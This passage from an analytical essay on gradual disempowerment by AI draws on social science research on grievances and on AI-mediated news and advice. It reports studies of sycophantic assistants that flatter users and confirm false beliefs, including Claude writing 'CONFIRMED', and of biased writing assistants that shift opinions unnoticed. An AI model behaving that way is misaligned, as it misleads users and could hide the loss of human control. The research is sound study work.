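The argument from slow change needs AI to take over gradually by the standards of human memory. AI's abilities are not improving that slowly. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter success rate, put the doubling time at about four months. At that slower rate, the length increases eightfold in a year:

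2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

Anyone who compared the AI systems of 2026 with those of five years earlier would see an enormous difference. But organizations are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving, so an AI system may be able to do a job that nobody has given it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports Census Bureau data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 78% of firms would take another 13 years to adopt it, and a person comparing the present with five years earlier would see a rise of about 30 points.

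Those 30 points fall between the model's 10-year and 30-year cases, but adoption figures do not measure how much control people have given up, so they give only a rough idea of whether the change will take years or decades. The change could also speed up, since firms that delay adopting AI may lose business to competitors that already use it.

Slow change across a society can also consist of many sudden local changes. Suppose a town has 30 institutions, including its bank, hospital and court, and each year one of them hands all its decisions to AI. Over any five years, the town loses human control of 5 ÷ 30 of its institutions, or about 17%, the same as in the slow version of the model. But the hospital's patients lose all their influence over it in a single year, and many of them would notice. The town could have a new group of angry people every year without anyone connecting their complaints.

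## Whether comfortable people object to losing control

A resident could also know that software runs her bank, her hospital and the local court and not mind, because her loans arrive in a minute, her appointments start on time and her income has doubled. The prediction that no grievance would form depends on a great many people reacting as she does. Whether comfortable people would react this way is a factual question, separate from the ethical question of whether they would be right to, because people can resent a harmless change or be content with a real wrong.

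### Deprived compared with whom

How much hardship people face does not reliably predict how much they complain. In surveys of American soldiers during the Second World War, men in the Army Air Corps expressed more frustration about promotion than military policemen did, although the air corps promoted its men much faster. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer reasoned that airmen compared themselves with other airmen, many of whom had been promoted, rather than with policemen. He called this relative deprivation, the judgment that one has less than one deserves compared with others or with one's own past.

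W. G. Runciman's *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966) gives a more exact definition. A person is relatively deprived of something if she lacks it, sees that someone else has it (or that she once had it or expected to), wants it, and thinks it feasible that she should have it. The bank customer who used to argue her case with a loan officer now lacks that chance and remembers having it. But if the software approves her loans, she may no longer want to argue, and if every bank uses similar software, she may think it unrealistic to expect a hearing. Either attitude would keep her from feeling deprived, even though she knew exactly what had changed.

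Runciman also distinguished feeling personally deprived from feeling that one's group is deprived. A dismissed loan officer may envy a colleague who kept his job, or he may think that bank employees have lost out to the bank's owners. Only the second gives him a reason to make demands on behalf of others. When Runciman surveyed people in England and Wales in 1962, he found that many manual workers compared themselves with others much like themselves, and so resented inequality less than its size might suggest. If everyone in a town lost influence to AI equally, they would have no luckier neighbors to envy, and would have to compare the present with the past, or themselves with the few owners and officials who still had a say.

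Ted Gurr applied the idea to political violence in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He defined relative deprivation as a gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. He counted power as well as material welfare among the things people feel entitled to, so people whose incomes doubled could still feel deprived of power. They would feel this way if they went on expecting as much influence as before, but not if their expectations fell as fast as their influence. In 1962, the political scientist James Davies had linked revolutions to a sharp reversal after years of improvement that raised expectations. People would face the same sequence if the prosperity later ended.

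### Noticing a gap and resenting it

Researchers have tested relative deprivation hundreds of times, with mixed results. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, combined 210 studies with 186,073 respondents to find out why. The outcomes ranged from protest and prejudice to theft and poor health, and their average correlation with relative deprivation across all tests was only 0.13.

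The correlation depended heavily on what the researchers had asked. Many had asked only whether people saw a gap between their own situation and someone else's. Others had asked whether the gap was unfair or how people felt about it. Tests that asked about feelings or fairness had an average correlation of 0.17. It rose to 0.20 when they also matched the comparison to the outcome, for example by using deprivation of a group to predict behavior on behalf of that group, and to 0.23 when the measures were reliable as well. Tests with none of these features averaged 0.08. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

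0.08² ≈ 0.6% and 0.23² ≈ 5.3%

Even the better figure leaves most of the variation unexplained, though figures of that size are typical in social psychology. Across nine projects with direct questions about anger or resentment, the correlation was 0.34, but only 2,036 people took part.

Feelings about fairness matter because people who think they deserve less have little reason to resent a gap, however large. People also distinguish what they expect from what is just. One researcher asked employees of a manufacturing company to draw up the pay plan they expected and one that would be fair, and the two plans differed significantly. Similarly, a resident who expects software to decide her housing application may think a person should decide it.

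These results do not directly compare felt injustice with hardship. Smith and colleagues left out 202 studies that had inferred deprivation from facts such as a person's income or education, because nobody had asked the respondents whether they saw themselves as deprived. Asking about feelings did not improve the prediction of collective action (the correlation was 0.14 with feelings and 0.15 without). An earlier meta-analysis by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) found that felt injustice predicted collective action better than a less emotional judgment of unfairness, so the evidence about protest is conflicting. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so people may have come to feel deprived because they joined a protest.

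Comfortable people can therefore still have a grievance, since the airmen had the better prospects and complained more. But a comfortable person who notices that she has lost influence will feel aggrieved only if she thinks she deserved to have that influence.

### What people pay to keep a decision

If people value control only for what it gets them, they should not regret losing it to a machine that makes better decisions. Several economists have tested this by measuring how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision.

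*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, measured how much people value the right to decide, apart from the money it brings them. One player could either keep the right to choose a project or hand it to a second player. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost that player more money but made the project more likely to succeed. The first player stated the minimum effort the second would have to make for him to hand over the right. If he cared only about money, he should have found keeping the right and handing it over equally attractive at that minimum.

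The experimenters then turned the two options into lotteries with the same odds and payoffs but no decision to make, and asked the first player to value each one. On average, players valued the lottery that came from handing over the right about 17% more than the one that came from keeping it. They had required more to give up the right than the money alone could justify. The difference was the value they placed on deciding for themselves, and a large majority of participants placed a positive value on it.

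Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler choice. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions and estimated their own chances of answering some correctly and a partner's chances of answering others. They then chose whose answer would decide whether they won $20. Suppose a participant gave herself a 50% chance and her partner a 55% chance:

0.50 × $20 = $10 and 0.55 × $20 = $11

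If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

In a 2012 working-paper version, Owens and colleagues put that sacrifice at between 62 cents and $1.19. The most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants paid something to rely on themselves, and a few paid to avoid it. The average may be too low because participants saw their own estimates on the screen, which made it obvious when they were giving up money. In a version of the experiment without estimates, participants bet on themselves more often.

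Korting found a similar premium in research related to schemes that let a power company adjust a household's electricity use remotely. Participants valued keeping control of a decision at 9% to 32% more than it was worth to them financially. The premium changed with the stakes and the probability of losing control, so one percentage may not fit every decision.

The amounts are small next to the gains that relative disempowerment might bring. A resident who would give up 15% of her income to keep a say would still be better off if losing it doubled her income. But a bet on a quiz lasts a few minutes and changes nothing else in a participant's life, so it doesn't show what she would want in return for her vote or the chance to address a judge. The participants were mostly students choosing between themselves and another student, not something far more capable. They also knew that they had a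 choice, unlike a customer whose bank has already bought the software.

People might also settle for very little control. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants choose between forecasting students' test scores themselves and using an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. In one experiment, fewer than half chose the algorithm when they couldn't change its forecasts. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, and it made little difference whether the limit was ten points or two. A hospital could perhaps avoid complaints by letting patients adjust an AI's decisions slightly, even if they could never overrule an important one.

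### Buying quiet with oil

Governments have long tried to give citizens income in exchange for giving up political influence. Specialists on the Middle East call a government a "rentier state" if it is funded largely by payments from abroad, usually for oil, and so has little need of its citizens' work or taxes. A government funded by AI profits would be in a similar position.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil and mineral wealth tended to be less democratic. He tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. The first, which he called the rentier effect, is that people have less reason to demand a say when their government taxes them lightly and spends generously. The second, the repression effect, is that oil money can pay for police and soldiers. The third, the modernization effect,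 is that growth from oil fails to bring the social changes, such as more education and specialized work, that tend to precede democracy.

Only the rentier effect describes people who are comfortable enough not to object. If repression keeps a country quiet, its people may have the same grievance as anyone else but be afraid to express it. Case studies give the rentier effect some support. One found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants whose money they had once needed. Another found that Jordan's government faced more demands for representation after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the region to demand democracy, even though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

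Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the whole pattern. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argued that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and did not find that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil or minerals. Many of their tests suggested the opposite. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites similar findings by Thad Dunning for Latin America, where oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbors. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money.

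Both sides measure how democratic a government is, which is poor evidence of how its people feel. Kuwait is more informative, because its citizens are rich and have elected a parliament, with interruptions, since the 1960s. In January 2011 the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food for every citizen. That November protesters stormed the parliament building over allegations of corruption, and the prime minister resigned. In October 2012 the emir decreed that each voter could vote for only one candidate instead of four, and tens of thousands of people marched against the change.

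The gifts may have kept other Kuwaitis at home, and people can protest about corruption without minding who governs. But the 2012 march was about a loss of political influence, and it took place in one of the world's richest countries. Kuwaitis also had an elected parliament to defend. Norway relied on oil exports for about 13% of its GDP in 1995 and stayed fully democratic, presumably because it was a democracy long before it found oil. People who already have political influence may be harder to buy off than people who have never had it, which matters because AI would take influence from many people who are used to having it.

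### A vote about who decides

In June 2016 Britain, another rich country, voted to leave the European Union. Michael Ashcroft, a businessman and former deputy chairman of the Conservative Party who commissions large political polls, surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted (Ashcroft 2016, *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*). Of those who voted to leave, 49% said their main reason was "the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK". Another 33% chose regaining control over immigration and borders, and 13% chose the lack of any say over how the EU might expand its membership or powers. Only 6% chose trade and the economy.

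Leave voters didn't generally think they were making a great sacrifice. In the same poll, 69% of them said that the decision might make the country a bit better or worse off, but probably not by much. In 2017, YouGov asked about larger losses, and 61% of leave voters said that significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying. The share fell to 39% when the question was about them or a family member losing a job. Telling a pollster that one would accept a loss is easier than bearing it, but few people could have given these answers if they had cared only about prosperity.

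The 49% figure needs some caution because respondents chose from reasons the pollster had written, most of them about control, in language close to the leave campaign's slogan, "take back control". When the British Election Study let people explain their votes in their own words, leave voters mentioned immigration more than anything else, though many also wrote about sovereignty. Someone who wants fewer immigrants may want control over borders mainly as a means to that end, and might have been just as angry with the British government if it had refused to reduce immigration.

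The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Brexit vote explained* reports that support for leaving the EU was strongest among groups "left behind" by rapid economic change, people with few qualifications who lived in places with few opportunities. Ashcroft found that about two thirds of council and housing association tenants voted to leave, compared with 43% of professionals and managers. Leave voters were also gloomier than Remain voters, and 58% of them thought life in Britain was worse than 30 years earlier. But 55% of people who owned their homes outright also voted to leave. Many of them were older, and age may explain their votes better than property does. Even so, many people with secure homes and pensions voted for a measure that its supporters justified mainly in terms of who makes decisions.

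Politicians had also spent years telling them what they had lost. In the early 1990s, Conservative rebels fought the treaty that created the EU. The UK Independence Party, founded in 1993, won more British seats than any other party in the 2014 European Parliament election. Ford and Goodwin, who wrote about the 52% to 48% referendum result in *A Nation Divided* (2017), had already been studying its origins and had published a book on support for Britain's radical right in 2014. Yet for most of the decade before the referendum, few people mentioned Europe when Ipsos MORI asked them, without prompting, to name the most important issues facing the country.

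Brexit therefore shows that loss of control can work as a grievance in a rich country when politicians name it, blame someone and offer a remedy. The EU was an easy target because it had a flag, a headquarters in Brussels and a treaty with a procedure for leaving. People who lost influence to many separately owned AI systems would have no single institution to vote to leave, so a politician would find it harder to turn their discontent into a ballot question.

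### Whether contented people have anything to complain of

One view is that people who would not object to losing control, even if a politician explained everything to them, suffer no injury, because nobody else is entitled to overrule their judgment of their own lives. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be the right thing to do.

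His argument depends on the AI being well aligned, which for him means much more than not trying to kill anyone. He says people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects and could handle problems that human governments can't. He compares people who insist on making the big decisions themselves to a ten-year-old in charge. He thinks people could do almost none of the work or the deciding and still live well, because what matters is whether the decisions are good for them or are what they would have wanted. He concludes that refusing to give up control "could be a grave mistake".

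Davidson also suggests that a handover could increase people's effective control. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which depends on whether people achieve their goals. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has better control over her health than one who tries to operate on herself. If a town wanted shorter hospital waits and an AI delivered them after human managers had failed for years, the town would have gained control in that sense.

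The comparison with a child is weaker than the one with a surgeon. Parents decide for a ten-year-old partly so that he can grow up and decide for himself, and outsiders can step in if they abuse him. A town under permanent management would never get to decide for itself. The surgeon's patient chose the operation, can ask for another opinion and goes home afterward. Davidson is surely right that delegating a decision is not bad in itself, but his argument is less convincing when people did not choose the arrangement or cannot end it, as in gradual disempowerment.

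### Wants that fit what is available

Contentment may also result from the loss of control. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, describes how people's desires can shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. Elster called these desires adaptive preferences. He distinguished this process from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might, which he thought compatible with autonomy. A pollster might be unable to tell a resident who stopped caring about local politics because she preferred gardening from one who stopped caring because the council no longer decided anything.

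Amartya Sen used the idea to criticize economists who measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are. He cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect so little that they did not see their condition as something to report, not because they were healthier. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, the widows had an injury they had not named.

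Martha Nussbaum argued that a society should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she listed ten capabilities that every society should secure for its members. One is control over one's environment, which includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. By that standard, comfortable residents who could no longer influence any decision would lack something important even if none of them missed it.

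This reasoning can be used to dismiss almost anyone's stated preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warned that outsiders are too quick to assume that deprived people do not know what they want. A woman who eats less so that her sons can eat more may know that she is hungry and may have judged that she will need their support in old age. Khader kept the idea of adaptive preferences but narrowed it to preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions and would probably change under better ones. She also insisted that outsiders talk with the people concerned to find out whether their preferences fit this description.

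Khader's test is hard to apply to relative disempowerment. Sen's widows had lived through a famine, but the residents of the prosperous town have good food, good health care and time for their friends. A critic who called their contentment false would have to show that a good life requires some influence, which is the point in dispute. Some people have never wanted to vote or sit on committees, and they are not obviously mistaken. The criticism would be stronger if residents who regained some influence came to value it, as Gaventa thought had happened in the Clear Fork Valley. Until somebody tries restoring their influence, a critic can suspect that the residents have adapted but cannot prove it.

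### A kindly master

Philip Pettit offers an objection that applies even if people are genuinely content. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. In his example, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because he can do so only while the master allows it. He therefore has reason to flatter the master and watch his mood. In Pettit's view, laws can restrict people without dominating them if those people can contest the laws and hold officials accountable for them.

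The town's residents might be in the slave's position. Their incomes and hospital treatment are excellent but depend on systems that someone else could change overnight, and the residents could not prevent it. Pettit's objection applies even if none of them is unhappy. It also helps identify who has wronged them. If an AI system has no will of its own, the master is the company or government that can rewrite its instructions.

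Defenders of the handover might answer that a well-aligned AI has no moods. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter make a related criticism of Pettit, arguing that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. If the chance is practically zero, they see little reason to call her unfree just because interference is possible. This is a serious reply when people know that the chance is tiny. But the residents would be relying on assurances about alignment that most of them could not check, and on whoever controls the system staying benevolent for decades. They may have good evidence for both, but they could not protect themselves if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

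### Consent and a way back

These objections are much weaker if people agreed to the handover and can undo it. Suppose the town's voters, after a long and honest debate, let an AI system run the housing office. They vote every four years on whether to continue, and the town keeps enough trained staff to take over again. If the voters can replace the system, they have not lost control of it, just as a client does not lose control of her affairs by hiring a lawyer.

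The suspicion of adaptive preference is much weaker when voters renew the arrangement even though they could easily end it. Elster suggested that necessity cannot explain why a person wants to do something if she is free to do otherwise. These voters would also satisfy Nussbaum, who requires only that people be able to take part. Sen similarly distinguishes fasting from starving because a person who fasts could eat.

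Most of Pettit's objection no longer applies either, since the system runs the office on terms that voters set and can change. But a vote every four years does not help a tenant whom the system wrongly evicts this week, or one who belongs to a minority that always loses the vote. Both tenants still need a way to appeal to someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

Consent is worth much less if people cannot later withdraw it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. Pettit likewise denies that people escape domination merely because they once agreed to it. A permanent handover would also bind children who had never voted on it, and they could reasonably object to that even if they were grateful to their parents for the prosperity.

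A town might also keep the legal power to reverse its decision but lose the practical ability. Its trained staff could retire, the supplier could write a ruinous penalty into the contract, or rival towns could grow so much richer with AI that going back would mean poverty. A penalty clause gives the supplier power over the town, so Pettit's objection would apply fully again. Poverty caused by competition would leave residents just as unable to go back, but it is harder to classify because no one in particular holds that power over them.

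Most people would not find out that they could no longer do without the software until they tried. A town could check by having its staff run the housing office without it for one week a year. If the staff could no longer do so, residents would learn that they could not leave an arrangement they had freely chosen, and some who had never minded the software might begin to object to it.

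## Whether AI-supplied news and advice can hide the change

Most residents would never see the town's staff try to run the housing office without its software. They would have to learn that nobody could do it anymore from another source, perhaps the news, a neighbor or a chatbot. If AI systems selected, wrote or ranked most of what residents read, those systems might omit the fact or explain it away. Whether residents would still find out depends on how much they rely on such systems and what other sources they can check.

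### News and advice from machines

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. The University of Oxford, which the institute is part of, says the survey covered almost 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Use is highest among people who follow the news intensively, so many of these users have other sources.

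The institute asked about standalone chatbots, so these figures leave out the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. Google withholds those summaries for some kinds of news query, especially about breaking stories, but shows them for background questions, and a gradual loss of control is more likely to come up as background than as breaking news. Social media and video networks, where software ranks much of what people see, reach far more people. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people in the same survey used these networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news websites and apps. If ranking counts as AI-mediated information, more than half of people already get some of their news that way.

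Advice may matter more than news, because someone refused a loan will probably ask what to do about it before reading an article on banking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites one survey in which nearly half of people under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, and another in which 30% of teenagers had turned to AI instead of a person for serious conversations.

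The public as a whole is suspicious of what chatbots say about the news. Only 20% trust it, while 37% trust most news most of the time. But 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust them, compared with 17% of those who don't, so the distrust is concentrated among people whom a slanted chatbot would not reach anyway. Users do seem to check. Across 27 of the countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source:

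4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%

That share is fairly high, although people may exaggerate how often they check. About a third of users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. A resident who did that would be relying on the AI to assess a newspaper that might have contradicted it.

### Influence that goes unnoticed

Researchers had the same worry about search engines before chatbots. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine. They could all open the same pages, but the top results favored one candidate for some participants and his opponent for others. The biased rankings raised the number of people who preferred the favored candidate by 20% or more. When the researchers put one page for the other candidate near the top, hardly anyone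 noticed the bias.

The participants were undecided and could consult only one search engine, and most of the Americans were reading about an Australian election they knew little about. Real voters also hear from friends and rival campaigns. Even so, the experiments showed that people can read freely, feel well informed and still not know that somebody arranged the order of the search results.

AI writing assistants can have a similar effect while people express their own opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set to continue their sentences in favor of one side. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone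 to argue that it is good for society. When the researchers later asked for their own opinion, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Few participants noticed that the assistant favored one side. Only 10% of those who agreed with it said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's side, so haste does not fully explain the result. However, the shift in opinion was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers measured it in the same session, on a question about which many people have mixed feelings.

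A March 2026 follow-up used harder subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. More than 2,500 people took part in its two experiments. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved people more than a list of ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the biased opinion in their own words. That cannot fully explain the shift, because people who accepted none of the suggestions moved too.

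Warning people about the bias before the writing task did not help, and neither did explaining it afterward. Their opinions still shifted. Warnings had worked better against biased search rankings, where Epstein, Robertson and others found in 2017 that alerts reduced the effect but did not remove it. Someone who knows that a list of results is biased can scroll down, but it is less obvious what a writer should do about a phrase she has already read.

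Practice might protect people better than warnings. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes that courses let an AI system fool students in harmless tasks, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Short videos based on a similar idea have helped people recognize manipulative content online. But Komissarov's evidence for AI comes from informal observations of his own students, and he calls the approach untested.

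Mor Naaman, who worked on both of the writing studies, points out that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. Hiding a loss of control from a whole country would be much harder. Suppose that one person in ten used the same biased assistant and that each user moved half a point:

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

Average opinion would move by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. That could decide a close vote, but many people would still object, and they could tell others. Writing assistants alone could hide the change only if nearly everyone used one and most assistants were biased in the same direction.

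### Arguing in the open

An AI system can change someone's mind without hiding its opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

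The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the unrestricted AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders.

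A dismissed loan officer trying to convince the town that its bank had given up control might therefore lose the argument to the bank's chatbot. The chatbot could answer each objection with a page of accurate claims about faster decisions and fairer rates. But he could also use AI. Participants heard only one persuader's case in each conversation, so the experiments did not test what would happen if a bank and its critics both had capable AI. The bank would have one important advantage, because customers already talk to its chatbot and would have to seek out his.

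### An assistant that takes the user's side

The most common distortion in current assistants is probably sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models from seven developers on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

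In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who had a sycophantic version came away more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and somewhat less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. These preferences give companies that train their systems to please users a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

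Sycophancy can also keep people from correcting a mistaken idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a task in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted whatever the user already suspected, and only 5.9% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw randomly chosen even numbers. The chatbot's examples could all be correct and still mislead, because they left out those that would have shown the user her guess was wrong.

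People often fail to notice this too. Most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with AI, could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. Yet a dozen of them already knew that chatbots can behave this way. When interviewers raised the subject, they recalled chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing.

A sycophantic AI assistant would hide a loss of control only from people who already believed that all was well. Suppose that three residents ask one why a bank refused them a loan. The first thinks her credit record must be poor, and the assistant helps her improve it. The second blames foreigners, and the assistant finds examples of foreigners with loans. The third suspects that nobody at the bank can overrule the software, and the assistant tells her she is right. The same sycophancy that misled the other two has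 given her a well-founded grievance. Sycophancy would make people more certain of their own explanations and less likely to agree on one, so they would be more likely to blame the wrong cause than to stay silent.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The largest study of how assistants affect their users' judgment is *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for three ways a conversation might disempower a user. In reality distortion, the user comes away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a conspiracy theory. In value judgment distortion, he lets Claude decide what is right or who is a bad person, and so adopts judgments that do not reflect his own values. In action distortion, he hands over decisions that depend on his values, for example by sending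 his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote.

The researchers could rarely see what a user did next, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to such harm. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying he regretted taking Claude's advice.

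| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but mild ones of each kind occurred in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software. With 100 million conversations a day, even the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

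Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it validated what users already thought, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED", and they built on each answer. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive. They asked what to do or whether they were wrong, and Claude answered instead of turning the question back to them.

Some of the severe cases involved people who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. They felt injured and knew whom they blamed, which would amount to a grievance except that the injury was probably imaginary. A sycophantic assistant might encourage a milder form of this misattribution in the town.

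The study's best evidence on whether people notice comes from user ratings. Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have actually acted or judged against their own values, but they remained above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

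Part of that contrast follows from the method. The researchers identified actions that went against a user's values partly by looking for regret, and a person who has just written "it wasn't me" is unlikely to press thumbs up. But the result for false beliefs makes sense without that explanation. A man who sends a cruel message that Claude drafted soon learns it was a mistake, because his girlfriend stops answering, whereas someone with a false belief may never encounter anything that contradicts it. If an assistant falsely told residents that their councillors still made the important decisions, most of them would have no occasion to discover the error and would rate the answer as helpful.

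Users who leave ratings differ from other users, and Anthropic expects very good and very bad conversations to be overrepresented among those they rate. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so it does not show how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. The researchers found signs of distorted value judgments in the rated sample but not in the larger one. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed.

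*Who's in Charge?* has four authors. Two worked at Anthropic at the time, and the company supplied the conversations. The other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had a stake in its theory. Anthropic did publish results that reflect poorly on its product, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. The researchers released their grading instructions so that other developers could repeat the work, but outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the grades.

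The study does not test whether Claude hides changes in who runs society. It mainly concerns people's private lives. It also assesses each conversation separately, so it would miss an assistant that gave a slightly reassuring answer about the bank every few weeks for ten years.

### When other evidence is within reach

A heavily slanted assistant would matter less if people could easily find a better source and used it. In a study published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to software that gets around China's internet censorship, and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those who received the software never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on foreign news sites.

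Chen and Yang then encouraged some of the students to read the foreign press by giving them quizzes on it. The quizzes ran for a few months and offered small rewards. These students began reading uncensored news and kept doing so after the rewards stopped, and some later paid for the software themselves. They became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Apparently, they had seen no reason to look for this news earlier because they didn't know what they were missing.

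This is a problem for the argument that leaders and citizens could consult truthful AI advisers, because people might not read truthful advice even if it were free. But the students' lack of interest was not permanent, and a scandal or an election might prompt interest in the town as the quizzes did in Beijing. However, the students were at elite universities, the experimenters reached them one by one, and those who learned something passed little of it on to their roommates.

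David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a similar experiment in the United States, where the press is free. In September 2020 they paid about 300 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. After a month these viewers were 5 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Watching CNN also made them more likely to say that Fox would not report it if Donald Trump did something wrong.

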